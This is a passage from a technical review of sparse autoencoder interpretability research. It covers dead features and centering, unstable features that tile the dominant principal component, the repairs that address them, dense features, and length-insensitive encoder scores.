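| 30 or more | 50% to 70% | 2 million |

At a γ of 30 or more, between 75% and 90% of all features were still dead after 2 million steps.

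The bias learns slowly because its effect doesn't grow with the input. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a bias coordinate needs about ten million steps to reach 1,000. An encoder weight needs about 100 steps to change by 0.01, which changes the score by 10 on an input of 1,000. Simon and colleagues confirmed the difference with an optimizer that gives every parameter updates of the same size. Features captured the mean within a few thousand steps, regardless of its length. After a million steps, the bias had reached about 60% of a mean of length 10 and had barely moved toward one of length 200.

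The bias b then learns even more slowly because the features quickly reconstruct the mean, which leaves little error to push b toward it. At γ = 20, Simon and colleagues found that the bias learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when the features were frozen, but only 87% after a million steps when the features trained alongside it.

So γ determines how many features start out dead, but the absolute length of the mean determines how long they stay dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have the same γ and started with the same death rate, but the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After equal training, 98% of the features were still dead in AlphaFold3 and 83% in ESM3. AlphaFold3's activations have 384 coordinates, so at least one coordinate of the mean must exceed 4,000. Even at 0.001, the highest learning rate Simon and colleagues tried, b would need more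 than four million steps to reach that value. In their standard run of 100,000 steps, b covered less than 0.3% of the distance.

This may also explain why Gao and colleagues found that a very wide range of learning rates for the bias b worked about equally well, even though they noted that the rate should in theory grow with the length of the activations. They had scaled their activations to length 1 and started b at the geometric median, so b hardly had to move.

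### What auxiliary losses can and can't revive

The common remedy for dead features is an extra loss that gives them a gradient. Gao and colleagues' version, AuxK, measures how well a set of dead features, typically 512, can reconstruct the part of the activation that the SAE missed. Without any remedy, up to 90% of the features in their tests were dead. When they used AuxK and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, only 7% of the features were dead in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4 activations.

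AuxK applies ReLU to the dead features' scores, so a feature with a negative score still gets no gradient. It also doesn't make b learn faster. In the synthetic experiments, it helped by preventing new deaths. When the strengths of the first active features fall, some fall so far that the features' scores become negative on every input. At γ = 20, these new deaths canceled half of the gain from the lower bar for entering the top k, and at 30 or more they canceled nearly all of it. AuxK gives a gradient to features with positive scores outside the top k, which helps keep those scores above zero. For γ between about 10 and 20, this can determine whether the dictionary recovers. At higher values, most of the permanently negative features were negative from the start, so AuxK gives them no gradient.

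Ghost gradients, an older loss with the same purpose, also failed to fix dead features caused by the mean. Simon and colleagues suspect it failed for a similar reason, since the gradient shrinks exponentially as the score becomes more negative.

### The effect of centering

Starting b at the center of the activations removes their constant part before training begins and adds no computation when the SAE runs. In AlphaFold3, this lowered the initial death rate from 98% to below 5%. At layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead by the end of training without centering. AuxK reduced this to about 25%, and centering reduced it to almost none.

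Centering can also eliminate dead features in SAEs that don't use TopK, but the SAE may not stay sparse. JumpReLU SAEs use a learned threshold for each feature instead of a fixed k. On the vision model DINOv2-L, centering cut their share of dead features from 62.8% to zero, with about the intended 64 features active per input. On AlphaFold3, the share also fell to zero, but more than 640 features were active at a time, so the result was no longer sparse.

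A lower death rate is useful only if the additional features are meaningful. The true directions are known in the synthetic data, so Simon and colleagues found the learned feature with the highest cosine similarity to each one and averaged these similarities. At γ = 40, the average was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. A dictionary of 100 random directions in 50 dimensions would average about 0.35, so the SAE without centering had learned almost nothing about the true directions.

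The ESM3 evaluation used 187 biological concepts from the protein database SwissProt. A concept counted as found if any single feature predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

| Features in the dictionary | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
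| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centered SAE with 2,048 features found more concepts than the uncentered one with 8,192. This result comes from one layer of one model, and the concepts had already scored at least moderately in an earlier protein model, ESM2.

It is less clear whether centering improves individual features. In another run at the same layer, only about 1,400 of 8,192 features were alive without centering, so the largest uncentered dictionary may have had fewer live features than the smallest centered one. Simon and colleagues also scored each feature by the similarity of the inputs that activate it most strongly. Centering doubled the number of ESM3 features that scored above 0.5, but it more than tripled the number that scored above zero, from about 1,500 to about 5,000, so a smaller share of those features scored above 0.5. The ESM3 results support the claim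 that centering produces a larger number of useful features, but they provide little evidence about whether a typical live feature becomes easier to interpret.

### LayerNorm as a substitute

Many SAE pipelines already normalize each token, so Simon and colleagues tested whether this makes centering unnecessary. They applied LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, and rescaled the result to length √d. At layer 24 of ESM3, the share of dead features fell to about 20%, but the SAE found fewer biological concepts than one trained on the untreated activations. On synthetic data with γ = 40, most features stayed dead and the SAE recovered the true directions less well.

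Normalizing each token separately can't remove an offset that all tokens share. It can reduce the absolute size of the mean, so b doesn't have to move as far. This would explain the partial recovery in ESM3, but not why the SAE found fewer concepts. Simon and colleagues leave open how LayerNorm works in models whose tokens vary more in activation norm.

### Mean or geometric median

The mean isn't always the best center. In the four models where a few tokens with very long activation vectors pull the mean away from the other tokens' activations, subtracting it can be worse than subtracting nothing. The table shows the percentage of features that are dead before training, at the layer of each model where the choice of center mattered most.

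| Model and layer | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6 | 59.0 | 2.3 |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1 | 89.0 | 0.0 |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5 | 88.3 | 0.0 |

As in the five-token example, subtracting a distorted mean gives all the ordinary tokens a new common offset. The geometric median avoids this and takes little computation. Simon and colleagues estimated it from only 500 tokens using Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly averages the activations while giving distant ones less weight. Taking the median of each coordinate, or dropping extreme tokens before averaging, gave essentially the same results in these models.

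### How earlier work set the bias

Anthropic started b at the geometric median in its 2023 work on a one-layer language model, at the beginning of the current wave of SAE research. The encoder in that work subtracted b. Anthropic's February *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a side effect of this subtraction. Neurons that are almost always silent get a small constant value, and the encoder can use these constants to lower the scores of features that rarely fire.

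Others adopted the practice on limited evidence. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, from early 2024, credits the geometric median with helping to avoid both dead features and features that are active too often, but says the mean was possibly just as good. It reports no experiment that isolates the choice. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept b in the encoder and called it the "centering term". Gao and colleagues also used the geometric median, but attributed having few dead features mostly to AuxK and the matched encoder and decoder.

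Anthropic's April *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an encoder that no longer subtracts b, with both biases starting at zero, and gives no reason for the change. Fewer than 1% of the autoencoder's features were dead at the end of training. This can be consistent with the results from protein models, because the offset may have been small in Anthropic's models, and its recipe differed in other ways too. The low number of dead features shows why a language-model researcher could leave out centering without noticing a problem.

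A later recipe deals with the mean indirectly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) for January, the decoder's bias still starts at zero, but each feature's encoder bias c starts at a value chosen from data so that every feature is active equally often. Anthropic considered this important for avoiding dead features. The encoder's output shows why it should help:

W(x − b) + c = Wx + (c − Wb)

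Subtracting μ before the encoder is equivalent to adding −Wμ to its bias, so choosing c from data can cancel the constant part of every score. The decoder still has to learn to add the mean back. The same recipe penalizes features for being inactive, so even features with negative scores get a gradient. This penalty should therefore reach the dead features that AuxK can't, though Simon and colleagues didn't test this.

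Current software still offers several options for handling these biases. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, the guide to an SAE training library, recommends starting the decoder bias at the geometric median and using average scores to set the encoder bias. An example configuration from Decode Research explicitly turns on decoder-bias subtraction. Anyone comparing rates of dead features from two papers needs to check whether the encoder subtracts a bias and what that bias's initial value was, since subtracting a bias of zero does nothing.

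### Where centering changes little

GPT-2 and Pythia gain little from centering. Before training, 10.3% of features were dead at the worst layer of Pythia-410M and 32.7% at the worst layer of GPT-2. Centering removed these dead features, but ordinary training revives such features anyway. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on all the language models in their main comparison. Centering is still a sensible default for GPT-2 and Pythia because it takes negligible compute and made results less sensitive to the learning rate in models with a larger offset.

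Centering also doesn't prevent features from dying during training. In a centered ReLU SAE for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the offset left no features dead at the start, but about 80% died under a strong sparsity penalty. Learning rates that are too high can also kill features. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, with the same sparsity penalty, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had 3.1% of features alive at a learning rate of 0.001 and 35.6% at 0.00075. Both SAEs were trained on the same layer, so γ was the same and can't by itself explain the difference.

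Centering also does not help when the problem is the variance that remains after the mean is subtracted, either because activations occupy very few directions, as in the DNA model Evo1, or because rare spikes dominate the reconstruction error.

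## Sparse autoencoders: one dominant direction of variance

Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean from every activation before training their SAEs, so a constant offset can't explain what they found. They deleted the features of each SAE one at a time and ranked them by how much worse the model then predicted text. In GPT-2, the most important features were, unexpectedly, less likely than random ones to turn up in a second training run. About 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained on the same activations from a different random start, whereas about 27 of 50 features picked at random would have had none.

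After centering, most of the remaining variance in the middle layers of the models studied lies along the first principal component (PC1), mainly because of spikes at a few tokens. This is a problem because an SAE has to reconstruct PC1 accurately to reach a low error, but TopK doesn't determine which features should do it.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Suppose a centered activation is simply a multiple of PC1, x = av, where v has length 1 and a is positive. A single feature along v with strength a rebuilds it exactly. So do two features that lean away from v on opposite sides:

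d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any unit vector perpendicular to v, and θ is any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. If both features have strength a/(2 cos θ), their components along u cancel and their sum is av. Two more features, −d₊ and −d₋, handle negative a. The error is zero for every choice of u and θ, so the training loss is the same for all of them.

With a = 100 and cos θ = 0.2, each feature has strength 250 and contributes 50 along v and 245 to one side. A second training run might use a different sideways direction u′, perpendicular to u. That run's SAE would rebuild v just as well, but its features would have cosines of cos² θ = 0.04 with d₊ and d₋. Delisle and Tan count a feature as matched if some feature in the other SAE has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, so these features would count as unmatched.

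The example also shows why deleting one such feature increases the error so much. Without d₋, the reconstruction is 50 too short along v and 245 off along u, where the activation has no component, so the squared error is 62,500. Deleting both features leaves an error of 100 along v and none along u, for a squared error of 10,000. A ranking based on single deletions therefore ranks these features highly because deleting one breaks a cancellation, even if neither holds any information of its own.

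The same thing happens in trained SAEs. For each of the top 50 features, Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of its contribution perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, this did 97.5% as much damage as deleting the whole feature, and it did at least 71% as much in each of the nine models they tested. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the PC1 part of 141 PC1-aligned features at once raised the loss by 6.1 nats (natural-log units of cross-entropy) per token, while removing their perpendicular parts raised it by only 0.7.

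To find the responsible features, Delisle and Tan computed each feature's alignment, its squared cosine with PC1. Features with an alignment below about 0.01 matched across runs at the normal rate. Those with an alignment of 0.6 or more recurred in every run, but half of the ten dictionaries had none, and the others had only one or two. The 38 to 106 features per model with alignments in between, about 1% of the live features, almost never matched. Delisle and Tan call these features "tiles" because together they cover PC1.

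The number of tiles depends on k, the number of features that can be active at once. In GPT-2, the median was 35 tiles with k = 32 and 65 with k = 64, but only about 70 with k = 128. Doubling the size of the dictionary made no difference. On GPT-2's unusually long activations, about 63 of the 64 active features had an alignment of at least 0.01, which left almost none to represent anything else about the token.

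The two-feature construction proves that equally good solutions exist for a direction in isolation, but not that they are equally good inside a full dictionary. Delisle and Tan retrained only the PC1-aligned features 40 times from new random starts, and no attempt came within 1% of the error that the original features reached with the same amount of extra training. Perhaps the rest of the dictionary had already adapted to one arrangement of those features.

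Changing the initialization gives better evidence that the choice is arbitrary. When Delisle and Tan initialized one GPT-2 feature along PC1 and then trained as usual, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and matching among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. This isn't a good repair, though, because the error outside PC1 rose by about a tenth and the number of live features fell from 2,864 to 2,106.

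### Which features recur

The table shows the percentage of features that have a match in another run. Models are ordered by PC1's share of the variance, largest first. "Top 50" means the 50 features whose deletion does the most damage. The last two columns show the effects of two repairs, leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking and removing PC1 from the activations before training.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features left out | Top 50, PC1 removed |
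|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

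In the first six models, where PC1 holds more than 93% of the variance, the top 50 match less often than the dictionary as a whole. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, the top 50 match more often. Llama-3.1-8B falls in between, although its PC1 is about as dominant as GPT-2's. Its tiles are active almost only at the start token, and deleting PC1-aligned features accounts for less of the total damage from deletions.

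The problem affects only the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features match, compared with 46% of the top 150 and 60% of the top 300. Across all features, importance and reproducibility are weakly positively correlated in every model. But researchers often study the top of such a ranking first, for example when they trace which features produce a certain behavior.

Gemma's exception depends on how researchers measure importance. A method faster than deletion multiplies each feature's strength by the gradient of the loss. When Delisle and Tan ranked Gemma-2-9B's features this way, only 16% of the top 50 matched, compared with 92% when they ranked by deletion. Removing PC1 before training raised the 16% to 46.5%, still below the average for the dictionary, so PC1 can't be the only reason this method selects unstable features.

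### How a good score hides a large error

Variance explained is misleading for a related reason. The reconstruction error of an activation has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the total squared error. The total variance splits in the same way. If PC1's share of the variance is w, then

FVU = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(content)

where FVU(PC1) is the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and content FVU is the unexplained fraction of everything else. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so it accounted for less than 0.3% of their total error. Dropping that term gives

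FVU(content) ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

This approximation was within 0.2% of the measured value in all the models Delisle and Tan checked.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance, w, is 99.888%. If the total variance is scaled to 100,000, then 99,888 lies along PC1 and 112 lies outside it. The SAE leaves an error of 37, so its FVU is 0.037% and it explains 99.96% of the variance. But nearly all of that error lies outside PC1, where it amounts to 33% of the variance (37 out of 112). The reported FVU therefore understates the content error by a factor of about 890.

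As in the five-token example, a reconstruction can score well by reproducing PC1 exactly and nothing else. In Qwen, such a reconstruction would explain 99.89% of the variance, while the SAE, with 14,336 features, explains only slightly more, at 99.96%.

The distortion also reverses comparisons between models. The SAE trained on Gemma-2-9B has a lower content FVU than the Qwen SAE (0.22 against 0.33), but its total FVU is about 180 times higher (0.067 against 0.00037). Comparing total FVU across models, layers or token samples therefore requires checking PC1's share in each.

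An SAE with a content FVU of 0.33 can still have learned something useful. When Delisle and Tan rebuilt Qwen's content from the 64 principal components that were largest for each token, 47% of the variance remained unexplained, compared with 32% for an SAE on the same tokens. But content FVU still measures variance, so it gives the most weight to the remaining directions with the most variance, even if the model makes little use of them.

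### Removing PC1 and adding it back

The main repair, which Delisle and Tan call "bypass", means the SAE no longer has to reconstruct PC1. They subtract each centered activation's component along PC1, which is the same operation as all-but-the-top with a single component. They train the SAE on the result, then add the PC1 component and the mean back to its output. They have to restore the component because setting it to its average on every token raised Qwen's loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats.

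Bypass raised matching among the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5% in the models with the problem. It also reduced the error outside PC1, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. When Delisle and Tan put the reconstructions into the running models, Qwen's loss rose by 0.065 nats with bypass and 0.115 with the standard SAE, a 44% smaller increase. No other model improved by more than 11%.

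Part of the gain comes from using one more number per token, because the SAE still uses 64 features and PC1 adds its own coefficient. With k reduced to 63 to compensate, bypass kept 99% of its reduction in content error in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models. Removing more than one component helped little more. In Pythia-160M, matching among the top 50 was 4% with no components removed, 86% with one, and between 74% and 90% with two to 50.

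With bypass, the SAE no longer explains anything about PC1, which matters more in some models than in others. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 component with the average for its position in the text, the loss hardly changed in GPT-2 or Llama-3.1-8B, so in those models there is little to explain beyond position. In Qwen the same replacement raised the loss from 2.6 to 4.4, so its PC1 component also depends on the text, and a full account of the model would need to explain how.

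### Leaving aligned features out of the ranking

Retraining isn't necessary if the only aim is a better list of important features. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking for their standard SAEs. This removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of the live features, and the new top 50 matched about as often as with bypass. Filtering the ranking doesn't improve reconstruction, because the tiles are still in the dictionary.

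The new top features have smaller individual effects. In GPT-2, deleting one raised the loss by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. We'd expect this if much of the original damage came from broken cancellations.

An experiment on verb agreement suggests that the new lists are more useful. Delisle and Tan took pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They chose five features from a top 50, copied their strengths from one sentence into the other, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". Features from the original ranking never caused a switch in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Leaving out aligned features raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively, and bypass raised them to 7%, 38% and 2%. Neither repair made much difference in Gemma-2-2B, where about 64% of attempts succeeded with or without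 one, and nothing worked in Pythia-160M.

### Penalizing large strengths

The third repair adds an ℓ₁ penalty on the sum of the feature strengths to the TopK loss. This makes the solution less arbitrary by favoring features that point along the activation. In the two-feature example, the strengths add up to a/cos θ, which is 500 when a is 100 and cos θ is 0.2, while a single feature along v needs a strength of only 100. More generally, if features of length 1 rebuild an activation exactly, their strengths must add up to at least the activation's length, and they reach this minimum only if every active feature points along the activation.

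In GPT-2, a penalty with coefficient 0.3 raised matching among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features fell slightly, from 64.0 to 63.5, as did content FVU, from 0.1394 to 0.1387. Matching across the whole dictionary also rose, from 46% to 57%, which bypass alone did not achieve in GPT-2.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out the best solution for data that vary along a single direction, when the SAE has an ℓ₁ penalty and no TopK. The solution needs at most two features, which point in opposite directions. With a weak penalty, the best bias is the median. If more than half the data points share the lowest value, the median is that value, and one feature covers everything above it. Otherwise there are points on both sides of the median, and each side needs its own feature because feature activations can't be negative. A spike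 that occurs at one token in a hundred should therefore need only one feature.

In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the penalty made the solution more reproducible but did not concentrate PC1 in one or two features. The number of features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them matched across runs, compared with 3% without the penalty. The reason may be that real activations contain more than PC1. The feature with the smallest penalty for a token points along the token's whole activation, including any PC1 component.

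Other SAE designs fit the same explanation. ReLU SAEs with an ℓ₁ penalty had top-50 matching of 95% to 100% in all eight models in the comparison. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, reached only 11% in GPT-2. Their usual penalty acts on whether a feature is active, not on its strength. Adding a penalty of 0.1 that changed only the parameters setting the strengths raised matching to 89%. When the same penalty acted only through the encoder weights that both decisions share, matching was 10%. This is good causal evidence that unconstrained strengths cause the instability.

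The penalty coefficient has to be chosen carefully. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that also limited the size of the gradients, a coefficient of 0.3 left a median of 53 live features and a content FVU of 1.00, which is no better than returning the mean.

### What the repairs don't improve

Classifiers trained on SAE features gained almost nothing from bypass. Delisle and Tan fitted probes to the 20 most informative features on four text-classification tasks. Bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, and its effect on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.1. They selected features related to the labels, so they were unlikely to choose tiles even without bypass.

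Bypass improved interpretability in some models and reduced it in others. To measure this, one language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. With a Qwen model writing the descriptions, the AUROC for the top 100 features rose from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B and improved in five other models, though only slightly in Gemma-2-9B. It fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Scores for randomly chosen features changed much less. In most of the affected models, bypass seems to change which features rank at the top more than it makes a typical feature easier to interpret.

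The instability partly depends on how a feature is "deleted". Delisle and Tan also tried replacing a feature's strength, wherever it was active, with one of its own values from another token instead of zero. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 then matched without bypass and 85% with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 96.5% and 97.5%. The problem remained in Pythia-1.4B, with 27.5% before bypass and 95.5% after, and in Qwen, with 52% and 98%.

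A likely reason is that GPT-2's and Llama's tiles are active mostly at first tokens, where their strengths are nearly the same in every text. Replacing one such value with another hardly changes the reconstruction, so the cancellation remains. Llama 2 itself behaves similarly, since setting its massive activations to zero ruins the model, while replacing them with their averages does no harm. Researchers studying how the model uses differences between texts can avoid much of the problem by using this kind of replacement. In GPT-2, leaving the first token out when calculating importance also raised matching from 5.5% to 70%.

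### Crosscoders and vision models

The problem also affects crosscoders, which are SAEs that rebuild two sets of activations from a single set of feature strengths. Researchers use them to compare layers or versions of a model. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including two layers of the finished model and the same layer at two points in training. When they ranked features by their effect on the reconstruction, only 3% to 4% of the top 50 matched across runs. Removing PC1 from both inputs raised this to between 83% and 93% and cut the content error by 21% to 31%, while removing a random direction didn't help.

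If a crosscoder feature seems to distinguish two layers but belongs to an arbitrary set of features covering PC1, another training run could lead to a different conclusion about how the layers differ.

In the vision model DINOv2-base, total FVU is just as clearly misleading, but bypass helps much less. The SAEs had a total FVU of 0.013 but a content FVU of 0.343. Bypass lowered content FVU only to 0.333, while removing a random direction instead gave 0.344. Matching over all active features fell from 29% to 17% with bypass. The experiment used only 512 small training images, so it is weak evidence about vision models in general.

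Register tokens, which take over the extreme values from the image patches, nearly closed the gap between the two scores. In a version of DINOv2 trained with registers, total FVU was 0.428 and content FVU was 0.441. Total FVU was about 33 times higher than without registers, but content FVU was less than a third higher, so total FVU alone greatly exaggerates how much harder the activations became to reconstruct. Adding a register to the original model without retraining had nearly the same effect when the register took over the output of 50 neurons, but not when it took over the output of only two.

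### Seed dependence beyond PC1

Most features that fail to recur are unrelated to PC1. After bypass, between 44% and 68% of all features matched across runs, about the same as before. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had found that only 30% of the features in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B recurred across seeds, and that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an ℓ₁ penalty. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses.

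The largest study of whether features recur across training runs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, gives a more favorable picture of the important features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About half recurred in at least 95% of them, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The unstable features were active less often and usually responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

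This result can be true even though it seems to contradict the finding that the most important features are the least reproducible. It describes the average unstable feature, while that finding describes a small group at the top. If about 65 of the roughly 1,600 features in a tenth of the dictionary were tiles, as in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, only 4% of a random sample of unstable features would be tiles. Removing many features together also does less to expose broken cancellations than removing them one at a time. Checking whether the unstable features align with PC1 would test this explanation.

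Gerasimov and colleagues also found a more general version of the two-feature argument. Individual unstable features differ between runs, but they lie in nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace. They reproduced this with synthetic data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while a feature for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Each run recovered the plane, but its features pointed in different directions within it. PC1 is the extreme case, where the shared subspace has one dimension and features can point in different directions only if they have components outside it.

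In the same setting, the unstable share fell early in training and then leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Delisle and Tan used samples of only five million tokens, so limited training data probably explains part of the low matching across their dictionaries. The ℓ₁ design almost eliminated unstable features in the larger study, but at similar sparsity it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Delisle and Tan's small penalty on top of TopK did not reduce the variance explained in GPT-2.

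Whether features match across runs also depends on how a match is defined. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares features by their strengths on the same tokens rather than by their decoder directions. By that measure, the features in the two-feature example match perfectly, because their strengths are a/(2 cos θ) whatever the sideways direction. Tiles that are active only at first tokens would probably look stable too. Comparing strengths shows whether features from two runs respond to the same inputs, but anyone who wants to delete a feature or steer with it also needs its direction to be reproducible.

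The number of runs also matters. In an experiment with five SAEs in the same paper, the choice of seeds caused about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of documents. Most of Delisle and Tan's confidence intervals account only for the choice of articles. But they repeated the GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds and resampled both seeds and articles. The intervals for top-50 matching were 5.0% to 8.1% for standard SAEs and 59% to 69% with bypass. This difference is far too large for the choice of seeds to explain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error whenever researchers evaluate an SAE.

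### Dense features

Many SAEs contain dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. A sparse dictionary isn't supposed to have them, and some researchers have tried to train them away. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these features reflect something real in the model. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned dense features.

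Dense features often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so together they cover both directions along a line. One such pair in Gemma lies close to PC1, with a cosine above 0.75, and it persists when the sparsity or dictionary size changes. Other dense features track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, affect how confident the model's predictions are, or promote words that begin with a certain letter. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and the pair near PC1 had no obvious meaning.

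PC1 is a real property of the activations, even if the SAE features that tile it are arbitrary. An SAE that represents PC1 with one opposed pair has found that direction. This is the aligned solution seen in Gemma, which is also the family in which deletion selects reproducible features. An SAE that spreads PC1 over 60 leaning features is responding to the same direction, but none of those features individually corresponds to anything in the model. Comparing SAEs trained from several seeds can distinguish the two cases, but removing a subspace and retraining can't, because the features would disappear in both.

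The pairing comes from the SAE, not the model. Feature strengths in a standard SAE can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions needs two features. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative strengths. The same theory predicts that a quantity active less than half the time gets one feature and a denser one gets two. This fits the observation that dense features are active on at most about half of all tokens.

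The PC1 in Gemma's dense pair may also differ from the PC1 that massive activations produce. According to Delisle and Tan, the public SAEs that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied exclude start tokens. Without special tokens, PC1's share of the variance in the middle of Gemma-2-2B falls from 77% to 15%. A direction that still stands out after this exclusion describes variation among ordinary tokens, so removing it before training could discard part of what researchers want the SAE to explain.

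## Sparse autoencoders: token length and excluded tokens

Transformer layers normalize each activation before using it, so its length has little effect on them. An SAE trained on the residual stream receives the activation at full length, and its feature scores grow in proportion to that length. A few very long activations can therefore influence the SAE far more than they influence the next layer. To reduce this influence, researchers have tried making the SAE less sensitive to length and leaving out the tokens with the longest activations.

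Naihin and Stambler tested how much activation length affects Qwen3-8B's predictions. At layer 18, they swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Length still has some effect because later layers keep adding to the residual stream, and the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. In a test at layer 18 that multiplied lengths by between 0.5 and 5, a random new direction disrupted predictions only 3.5 times as much as the change in length. At layer 9, the ratio was 2.2.

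### A score based on the angle

An activation's length scales all its feature scores equally, so it hardly affects which features TopK selects. Naihin and Stambler mainly used BatchTopK, which keeps the kN largest scores in a batch of N tokens so that difficult tokens can use more features. Because BatchTopK compares scores across tokens, length can determine which ones it keeps. For example, a feature with a cosine of 0.1 to an activation of length 5,000 scores 500, while one with a cosine of 0.9 to an activation of length 200 scores 180.

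Their alternative limits the effect of length:

sᵢ(x) = m ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) + cᵢ

Here x is the activation after the SAE has subtracted its decoder bias, m is a learned scale, and cᵢ is the feature's encoder bias. When the exponent a is 1, this is the usual inner product up to a constant, and when a is 0, it depends only on the angle. The exponent is learned, either as one value for the whole dictionary or separately for each feature.

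Using the cosine alone fails because the decoder has to rebuild the activation at its full length. Eighty features with strengths of at most 1 can add up to a length of at most 80, but activations at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B have a typical length of about 407. In an early run at that layer, 97% of the features died and the SAE explained less than 1% of the variance. A learned scale with no exponent raised the explained variance to 45%, but 76% of the features were still dead.

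The main comparison used layer 18, 500 million tokens, 65,536 features and an average of 80 active features per token. Top-1 probing finds the feature that best predicts a label and measures how well a classifier works using only that feature. The scores here are averaged over eight datasets. The first two rows of the table are averages over three training runs, and the other rows come from one run.

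| Measure | Inner product | One learned exponent | One exponent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Top-1 probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Top-5 probing accuracy | 0.789 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| Top-1, language of a text | 0.644 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Top-1, sentiment of a review | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 |
| Features a language model could describe well | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

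The cosine score greatly improved probing, but it didn't improve reconstruction or make the typical feature easier to describe. On sentiment, only the version with separate exponents lost accuracy, and the version with one exponent did slightly better than the inner product, though Naihin and Stambler treat sentiment as an exception where length carries useful information.

The learned exponents were far below 1. The shared exponent was 0.26, so a token ten times as long got scores only 1.8 times as large. The separate exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5. Naihin and Stambler conclude that training favors direction over length. But they started every exponent at 0, so training raised most of them, and they leave testing other starting values to future work. At layer 27, the average separate exponent was still growing, from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.36 after 500 million.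 The exponent also depends on the loss, falling to −0.4 when they compared normalized activations instead of raw ones.

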